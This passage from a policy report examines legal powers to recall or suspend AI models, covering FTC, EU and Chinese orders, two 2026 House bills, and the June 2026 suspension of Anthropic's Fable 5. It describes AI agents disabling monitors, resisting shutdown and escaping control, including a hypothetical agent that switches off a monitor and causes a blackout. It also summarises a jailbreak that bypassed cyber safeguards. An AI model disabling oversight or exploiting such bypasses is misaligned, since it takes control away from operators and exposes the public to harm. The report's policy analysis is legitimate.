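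A ban on updates would affect a downloaded AI model much less, because the model can keep working for years without them. A ban on transactions could still stop American companies from hosting it.

Courts have blocked some emergency orders. The 1977 Act exempts "informational materials" such as films and news, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they stopped the government from banning TikTok. A developer could argue that its chatbot's answers are also informational materials.

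### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has made companies destroy AI models. Its main legal basis is section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. It also enforces a law on children's online privacy. The reasoning is that a company shouldn't keep the benefit of data it had no right to use.

| Company | Year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
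|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo storage app | 2021 | It misled users about facial recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | Those photos, face data taken without consent, and facial recognition models developed with users' photos |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers | 2022 | Its weight-loss app collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent | The data, and any models or algorithms developed with it |
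| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | Its facial recognition system wrongly identified customers as suspected shoplifters | The images, and any models or algorithms developed from them |

WW also paid $1.5 million. Rite Aid had to tell outside companies that had received its images to delete the images and anything they had developed from them. It also agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years.

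Rite Aid's case is the most relevant to a recall because the complaint was mainly about how the system behaved. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, which led employees to follow, search or accuse innocent people. This resembles a product defect that appears in normal use. But the order was directed at Rite Aid as a user of the technology, so it did not stop the suppliers from selling their products to others.

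None of these orders came quickly. Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020, more than three years before the settlement. The deadlines are shorter once the FTC has an order. Everalbum, for example, had 90 days to destroy its models. A company that contests an FTC complaint can have a trial before an administrative judge, then appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court. All three companies settled instead, so no appeals court ruled on whether the FTC can force an unwilling company to destroy a model.

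A large language model would be a much harder case. Suppose a developer trains one on 10 trillion words, 50 million of which (0.0005%) it collected unlawfully from children. An order like WW's, which covered models developed even partly with the children's data, would require the developer to destroy the whole model. Deleting the 50 million words from the training files wouldn't remove what the model had learned from them, and retraining could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A court might well consider this disproportionate, especially if the data made no noticeable difference to the model. The FTC could answer that a developer could otherwise keep unlawful data by mixing it with enough lawful data.

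### Data protection orders

European privacy regulators have acted faster. Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows them to restrict or ban a company's use of personal data. A chatbot can hardly operate without such data, because users type in their names, health problems and family disputes. A ban can therefore amount to a suspension of the service.

Italy's data protection authority used this power against ChatGPT on March 30, 2023. It objected that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for training on personal data, did not check users' ages and did not properly tell people how it used their data. It also objected that ChatGPT could give false information about people. The order took effect immediately, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy within about a day.

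In April the authority listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI added an age check for Italian users, explained more clearly how it used data and gave people a way to object to training on their data. ChatGPT returned on April 28, four weeks after the block. The authority therefore got the service changed without requiring a new model. In December 2024 it also fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

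On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them, and gave it 20 days to reply. DeepSeek answered that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On January 30 the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the weights of its models and run them without sending data to the company.

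A company can challenge such an order in the national courts, and in Italy it normally has 30 days to do so. The order remains in force unless a judge suspends it.

In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, accepted that these authorities could order a developer to erase a model it had trained on unlawfully processed data. The board treated erasure as one of several possible measures, from which authorities must choose a proportionate one. The opinion brings European law close to the FTC's approach, and the same difficulty arises with large models.

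Privacy law still does not cover many defects. A regulator can act on false statements about a person, but a model that writes insecure code or helps design a weapon might not misuse anyone's data.

### Chinese correction and suspension orders

China's rules come closest to an ordinary power to order repairs. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 15, 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Even without an official order, Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training the model, and report it to the authorities.

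Officials can punish violations under China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Where those laws provide no penalty, Article 21 of the measures lets officials warn the provider and order a correction by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. Article 20 provides for technical blocking of services from outside China that break the rules.

The grounds for requiring a correction go well beyond safety. The measures prohibit discrimination and infringement of privacy, but also content that endangers "national unity" or undermines the socialist system. A model's answer about a forbidden political subject can therefore require correction even if it is true. Another country could adopt the procedure without adopting these grounds.

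A provider normally has 60 days to ask a higher authority to review an order, or it can sue in an administrative court within six months. The order usually stays in effect during the challenge. Chinese courts seldom confront the government on politically sensitive matters, so an appeal over censored content is unlikely to succeed.

Local officials have used these powers against small services. In 2024, regulators in Chongqing told an AI writing website to suspend its text generation for 15 days after the site produced prohibited content. In June 2025, the national internet regulator announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 products, including apps and small programs that run inside other apps. Many of them probably relied on someone else's model. Removing such an app doesn't change the model, and other apps can keep using it.

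## Proposed American powers and the case for and against them

Several bills in Congress would give the American government direct power to stop or restrict an AI model, but none is law. The two with the most detailed texts appeared in the House in July 2026. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department act before a catastrophe, while the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security act after an incident.

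### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a "frontier model" after finding that its development, deployment or internal use presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Frontier models are those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving otherwise unavailable help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

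The bill defines "imminent" only as "present or impending" and sets no minimum probability. One Secretary might act on a 1% chance of disaster while another waited for 50%, and both could claim to follow the definition. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises the same objection to more recent proposals in California and Congress.

The Secretary would normally first tell the developer about the danger and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If there were no time, the Secretary could skip this step, but would have to explain why in writing and offer the chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.

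The next step is a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary can issue it on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer then has 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the application. The Secretary must share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The government therefore bears the burden of proof, but that burden may not be heavy. By comparison, to stop distribution of a medical device, the FDA must find that serious harm is more likely than not.

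To extend the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. If the developer requested a hearing on time, the Secretary must decide that hearing before issuing the order. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

An order can be much narrower than a shutdown, applying only to certain customers, uses or means of access, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. It must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any correction that could remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the criteria or the danger has passed, and has 14 days to answer a developer's application to lift it. The bill gives no direct power to order a correction, but a developer that wanted the order lifted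 would usually have to make the one it describes.

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The judges can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but they can't substitute their own view of the danger. Before a final order, the courts can hear only constitutional claims. If the Secretary let a provisional order run for 45 days and then lapse, the developer might never get a judge to consider whether the evidence justified it.

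Breaking an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who breaks one wilfully can also go to prison for up to 10 years. The order also binds companies that knowingly help the developer break it, which could include a cloud host. It normally covers modified versions of the model.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An export control directive issued for that reason would be unenforceable. But the government could still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as keeping a technology away from a foreign rival.

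The Secretary would depend on others to identify dangerous models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, developers with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. Smaller frontier developers would not need a verifier, so the department would rely mostly on their own reports.

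### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Lieu says the bill is needed to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

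The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. It applies only to companies that offer the system through a hosted service or something similar, so it leaves out those that only release weights.

Each of these companies would have to prepare for a shutdown by having the technical ability to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When the department writes the detailed rules, it must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability, or moving an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version is a rollback, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention.

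The department can issue an emergency order only if a "covered incident" has already occurred outside testing. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by the model that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds do not require any damage. They include interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding a capability or action from a monitor, and "loss of control", which means pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend.

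This last definition is so broad that it could arguably cover an agent deleting a user's family photos. The order must be proportionate to the incident, so the department couldn't lawfully shut down the whole model over lost photos, but officials would decide what was proportionate before any court did.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

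The bill sets no end date for an order, no criteria for lifting it and no standard of proof. After notice and a hearing, the department could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it broke the emergency rules. Breaches of other duties, such as reporting a covered incident within 15 days, would carry fines of up to $2 million a day.

### One incident under both bills

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to maintain its equipment. On March 1 the agent turns off a monitor that keeps interrupting its work, then restarts the wrong machines, causing a blackout that costs businesses $150 million but hurts nobody. The agent's developer discovers that the same model has turned off monitors at three other electricity companies. Hospitals also use the model to schedule surgeries.

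The Kill Switch Act clearly applies, because the agent's unintended conduct has caused more than $100 million in damage. Turning off the monitor would probably be enough for it to apply even without the blackout.

The FRONTIER Act is harder to apply. The damage is far below $1 billion, but the Secretary has to consider what might happen next. If the same fault could foreseeably black out a large city, the evidence from the other three companies might justify an order.

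Suppose both departments issue orders on March 1, and the Commerce Secretary decides there is no time for advance notice. The developer contests each order on the last possible day.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible order | Move the electricity companies to an earlier version | Keep the model off electricity networks until it can no longer turn off monitors |
| Developer's deadline to contest it in the department | March 3 | March 11 |
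| Department's deadline to decide | March 8 | April 10 |
| When the developer can go to court | At once | After a final order, which must come by April 15 |
| When the order ends | No date set | April 15, or 90 days after a final order |
| Maximum fine for ten days of defiance | $200 million | $100 million for one continuing violation |

The developer could reach a court about six weeks sooner under the Kill Switch Act. But if it lost there, it could face an order with no end date, whereas under the other power the Commerce Secretary would need new findings to extend the restriction. The hospitals could keep using the model under either order if officials drafted it as narrowly as in the table.

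The bills' coverage differs more in other scenarios. If a researcher found a jailbreak that could cause a huge blackout but nobody had used it, the Commerce Secretary could act, but Homeland Security couldn't, because no incident would have occurred. If a chatbot recommended ten times the safe dose of a medicine and 12 people died over several months, the Kill Switch Act might apply, because its 10-death threshold doesn't require the deaths to happen together. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't apply, because bad medical advice is not on its list.

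So neither bill is a general recall law like those for cars or toys. A sycophantic update such as OpenAI's in April 2025 would probably fall outside both, unless officials could link it to at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

### What has happened to the bills, and what came after them

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Kill Switch Act was due for introduction the same day. OpenAI had disclosed an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving its models just days earlier, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

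The Hugging Face hack soon affected the debate over the FRONTIER Act too. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models and hoped for a September markup, the session where a committee amends a bill. By December there were more bills to choose from.

| Proposal | Main power over a model | Status in early December 2026 |
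|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Temporary suspension or restriction | House bill H.R. 9925 |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Would add orders for specific corrections | Summary published November 19 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown and milder measures after an incident | House bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Emergency orders and a power to block releases | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | New Senate bill |
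| Dario Amodei's plan | Blocking risky training | A company executive's proposal |

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who worked on the July bill with Obernolte, released a summary of her revised version on November 19. Her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, promised the full text later. Her revision would let officials order specific corrections, which makes it much closer to a recall law. Under the July version, if a stricter safety classifier would solve a problem, the Secretary could only restrict the model until the developer installed one. Under the revision, the Secretary could order the classifier and leave the model running in the meantime. The drawback is that officials would have to know which repair works, and the developer could blame them if it failed.

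Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, although he and Trahan are still talking. They also note that the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in force. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

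Trahan's colleagues Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on the same day. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" and civil penalties, with states free to go further. Maloy is a Republican, and the bill was the only bipartisan one of the three that Hashim and colleagues compared in early December.

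By then the outline had become a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. The Secretary of Commerce would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. For more than a year, then, the Secretary might have to decide on emergency orders without the standards and most of the test results the bill is supposed to provide.

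In September, while the Senate was working on its own framework, a coalition of advocacy groups sent its leaders a letter urging senators to have the government set binding safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* then reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee had unveiled a framework for catastrophic risks. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which followed around the start of December, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.

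In his November essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government be able to block risky training and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His plan also includes compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, but not a general pause. Most of these measures apply before a model reaches the public. They might prevent some recalls, but the government would still need a separate power to deal with faults that appear only after release.

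### The case for a power to compel

The main argument for compulsory recalls is that the power to order them makes voluntary ones more likely, as Bernstein argues about AI companions. The FRONTIER Act would work this way by giving developers a chance to fix a problem before facing an order. A developer that received a warning could install a new classifier over a weekend and avoid a public fight.

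The threat of suspension works only if the government is likely enough to discover the fault. Suppose a repair would cost a developer $5 million and a 45-day suspension would cost it $400 million. If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the government will find the fault and suspend the model, doing nothing has an expected cost of $20 million, so the repair is worth making. If the chance is only 1%, the expected cost falls to $4 million, and a company that cared only about money would leave the fault alone. Powers of inspection and testing may therefore matter as much as the size of fines.

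A power to compel could discourage companies from reporting problems. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that reported a loss of control would give the department grounds for an emergency order against it. The bill partly offsets this by requiring officials to consider voluntary disclosure when they set a fine, but this wouldn't help much if the company feared the shutdown more than the fine.

Supporters also argue that promises are not enough. In its letter to the Senate, the coalition accepts that voluntary transparency is progress but objects that it goes "only as far as tech companies will allow". Similarly, ARI would let private auditors gradually take over checking models, but it wants the government to keep the power to act when they fail. This seems right for rare, severe dangers, because a verifier can warn the developer and the Secretary but can't turn off a model that the developer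 insists on running.

Even people who distrust the government might support a recall law if it required deadlines, written reasons and a hearing, because it could give developers more protection than they have now. Officials can already stop a model, as the June 2026 directive showed, and a company has little chance to contest an export control order in court. How much protection the law would add depends on whether officials could avoid these requirements by giving a different reason for the same order.

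### Objections and safeguards

An administration could use an emergency order to punish a company it disliked or to extract an unrelated concession. The FRONTIER Act guards against this by requiring the Secretary to inform Congress of every order within three days, publish final orders with any necessary redactions, and lift an order when its stated conditions are met.

These protections are fairly strong for final orders but too weak for provisional ones. The Secretary doesn't have to publish a provisional order, and can choose the officer who conducts the hearing. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but appoints that person and can ignore the advice. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, which is a useful limit. Even so, a company that lost its main product for 45 days might give in to an unreasonable demand long before its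 case reached a judge.

American law sometimes allows the government to act first and hold the hearing later. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let health officials seize and destroy supposedly rotten poultry without a prior hearing, partly because the owner could sue afterwards. A developer under a provisional order would get a hearing within the department, but might never get an ordinary court case. The bill preserves the developer's right to argue that this is unconstitutional.

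Letting a judge review provisional orders within a few days would be a better safeguard. Consumer law goes further, since the Consumer Product Safety Commission must go to court to stop sales of an imminently hazardous product. The Kill Switch Act allows quick access to a court, but its broad definition of loss of control and its lack of an end date make it easier to abuse.

Another objection is that officials may not know enough to judge a model. Suppose the government tests 1,000 model versions, of which 20 are dangerous, and its tests flag 90% of the dangerous versions and 5% of the safe ones. It would flag 18 dangerous versions and 49 safe ones. If it suspended every version it flagged, nearly three-quarters of the suspensions would be mistakes.

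The FRONTIER Act would require a technical assessment before the Secretary made a formal finding, but only if the Secretary had already published relevant test methods, so a department that never published any could skip the assessment. Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but consultation cannot replace good tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses a different proposal, argues that required government testing is effective only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with new models. The same is true of emergency orders. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators inside companies would best address this objection, if Congress paid for enough of them.

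Opponents can also argue that the threat of a shutdown would discourage investment and slow useful work. Obernolte says that regulation must keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". The main safeguard against this in both House bills is that they cover only large models, so most start-ups would have no direct duties. Start-ups could still be harmed if the government suspended a model they had built their products on.

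Size thresholds can also exclude dangerous models. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a small company train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, the Secretary would have no power over it. The Kill Switch Act is more flexible, because the department must update its definitions every year.

The time limits in the FRONTIER Act limit the harm from a mistaken order, but 45 days is long enough for a rival to release a better model. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor section 8 would compensate a developer for an unjustified order. Compensation would make officials more careful, though it might also make them hesitate in a real emergency.

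The most serious objection may be that switching off a model harms the people who depend on it. A hospital that uses the model to schedule operations could lose it overnight because of a fault that affects only electricity companies. The FRONTIER Act allows but does not require the Secretary to exempt the hospital. The legal test covers only the danger from the model, not the danger from switching it off.

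The Kill Switch Act is better on this point. Companies would have to tell users about an order, and the department would have to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules. But it wouldn't have to consider them before issuing a particular order. An earlier version of a model might also have the same fault as the current one.

Both bills could borrow the FDA's limit on recalling devices that hospitals can't safely do without. To apply it to an AI model, officials would have to find out who depends on the model, how quickly those users could switch, and whether a narrower order would remove most of the danger. In an emergency they might have only a few hours, so developers would need to keep a list of critical customers and test backups in advance.

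## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government had none of the emergency powers in these bills when it sent Anthropic its directive in June 2026. The directive led to the first shutdown of a leading model for all its users, and the two House bills followed within six weeks. Much of the record comes from Anthropic or from unnamed people on either side, and the two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the order.

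### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners for defensive security work. The company had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their strongest models before release.

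Amazon researchers who were testing Fable 5 then found a way to word requests that got past some of its cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the finding reached the government almost by accident. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

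Accounts of June 12 conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to the President, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that it had refused. Anthropic's side denies refusing to fix anything. Both sides may be describing the same conversations, because a company that keeps asking for evidence as a deadline approaches can seem to be refusing. Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new safety classifier in 90 minutes, so its only choice was whether to pause the model.

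Anthropic had not paused either Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 when, at 5:21 p.m., it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Americans could legally have kept using both, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

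| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to the evening of June 12 | The public | A small number of vetted partners |
| June 12 to June 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to June 30 | No customers | US organisations on a government list |
| From July 1 | The public, first on Anthropic's own services and then through cloud companies | The listed organisations, with other partners to follow |

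### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, but the talks had stalled by the next day. Officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, but no developer knows how to build such safeguards.

The government made its first concession on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter in which Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access. Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The government knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

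Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety classifier. Anthropic had worked with the government to train it to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. If it missed one attempt in 100 and each attempt was independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers those instead.

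The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government, which had been alarmed by the old safeguards. But Anthropic's announcement contains no test results from CAISI, so outsiders can't tell what the researchers tried. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) credits CAISI with confirming the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't attribute that figure to CAISI.

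### How dangerous was the bypass?

Administration officials took the most serious view. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports their claim that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models.

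Anthropic's best evidence is its test of weaker models. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was one of those that reproduced Amazon's results. If the test is right, the shutdown didn't prevent attackers in China from obtaining anything in Amazon's report. The test doesn't rule out that a different bypass could have exposed more.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she wasn't completely independent. More than 80 security executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, though most of them had presumably not seen the report.

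Other evidence supports the government's concern. The UK's AI Security Institute quickly jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges. After two more days of testing, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, the institute could sometimes get the model to carry out several harmful steps as an agent. Xander Davies, who leads this testing at the institute, called it "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic was correct when it said on June 12 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but it didn't mention this progress. It is unclear whether officials relied on the institute's work.

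### What customers lost

Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so the number of people who depended on it must have been far smaller than the hundreds of millions of users Anthropic mentioned. Anthropic's other models kept working. Nobody seems to have published a total for customers' losses, and the evidence is mostly individual cases.

Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose, built its drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it sued the government, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and arguing that it could never win back the ground it lost to competitors during the suspension. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also lost access to the models while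 still evaluating them. The order therefore interrupted testing that could have shown how serious the problem was.

Companies that had built Anthropic's models into their products had to find out first whether they were affected. Software that automatically switched to the newest model might have started using Fable 5 without anyone choosing it. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their model names, aliases and fallback rules, and to ask whether any supplier was still sending requests to a suspended model. Moving to Opus 4.8 could keep a product running, but a company in a regulated industry might have to validate the replacement first.

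Cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models had to wait longer. Anthropic restored its own services on July 1 and promised to restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms as quickly as possible. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that service there resumed soon after. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to the models, and its report had set off the shutdown.

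Customers' contracts often didn't cover the suspension. The law firm Spencer Fane explains in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that service credits typically compensate for short outages, while a very long outage might let the customer cancel. The 18 days of export controls fell in between. The firm recommends clauses on government action that set out when fees stop, who pays for moving to another model, and when the customer can end the contract.

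### The government's reasons

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Privately, officials talked more about Anthropic's behaviour. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if the company had taken the bypass seriously and paused access or fixed it.

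Distrust had been building for months. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier Mythos model, then added about 50 more after officials had approved the list. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

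Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the fullest public defence of the order in July. At a House hearing covered by S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said no such review was required.

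About a day passed between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter, so the evaluation must have been either very quick or already under way. It seems more likely that it was already under way, given the security agency's earlier concerns. If so, officials had time to warn Anthropic before the release, but the company says they didn't.

### The episode as a recall

By the standards of ordinary recall law, the government did not specify the defect properly. Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026, carried by News Times). He named foreign military use as the danger but did not identify the fault that created it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had provided only verbal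 evidence of a possible jailbreak. NHTSA would have given a carmaker its supporting information before issuing any order.

The remedy was also broader than the stated danger. The export rule that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, but he applied it to every foreign national. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented, though the firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern.

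A brief suspension of Fable 5 is easier to defend than a long one. Officials had a report from a credible company and calls from others, and they couldn't know within a day how broadly the bypass worked. If it was universal, waiting could have been disastrous. The case for keeping the model offline grew weaker as engineers studied the report and found that other models could do the same things. A narrower order might have blocked cybersecurity requests and left the model available for everything else.

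Taking Mythos 5 offline is harder to justify. The reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5 had only vetted users, who were looking for vulnerabilities to fix. The government could have exempted trusted American users on the first day, as it did two weeks later. It could also have exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) warned that the controls might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

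Nobody outside the talks could tell what would end the suspension. On the first day, an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could do little to meet that condition. Later reports mentioned safeguards that couldn't be bypassed, and then a joint method for judging jailbreaks. Lutnick eventually cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded him.

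The final letter listed three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane points out that the specific terms of these commitments are secret and that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke them or if circumstances changed. Unlike an FDA recall, Anthropic's case has no formal end point.

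Anthropic also had no quick way to get an independent ruling. Lutnick's first letter explained how to apply for a licence, but applying would not test whether the order was justified. The company negotiated instead, and was not a party to Legion's lawsuit. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the court probably had little left to block.

Four members of Congress had noticed most of these gaps by June 18. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, what would end the restriction and who would decide. Three of the four, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, were behind the House bills that followed in July. The FRONTIER Act's rules on notice, repair and lifting an order address several of the letter's questions.

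### The charge of de facto licensing

Critics argue that the government created a licensing system for AI models without passing a law. The June 2 executive order expressly ruled out its use as authority for mandatory licensing, but ten days later Anthropic needed a licence. An administration official told Axios that any model at least as capable as Mythos would need to go through the administration.

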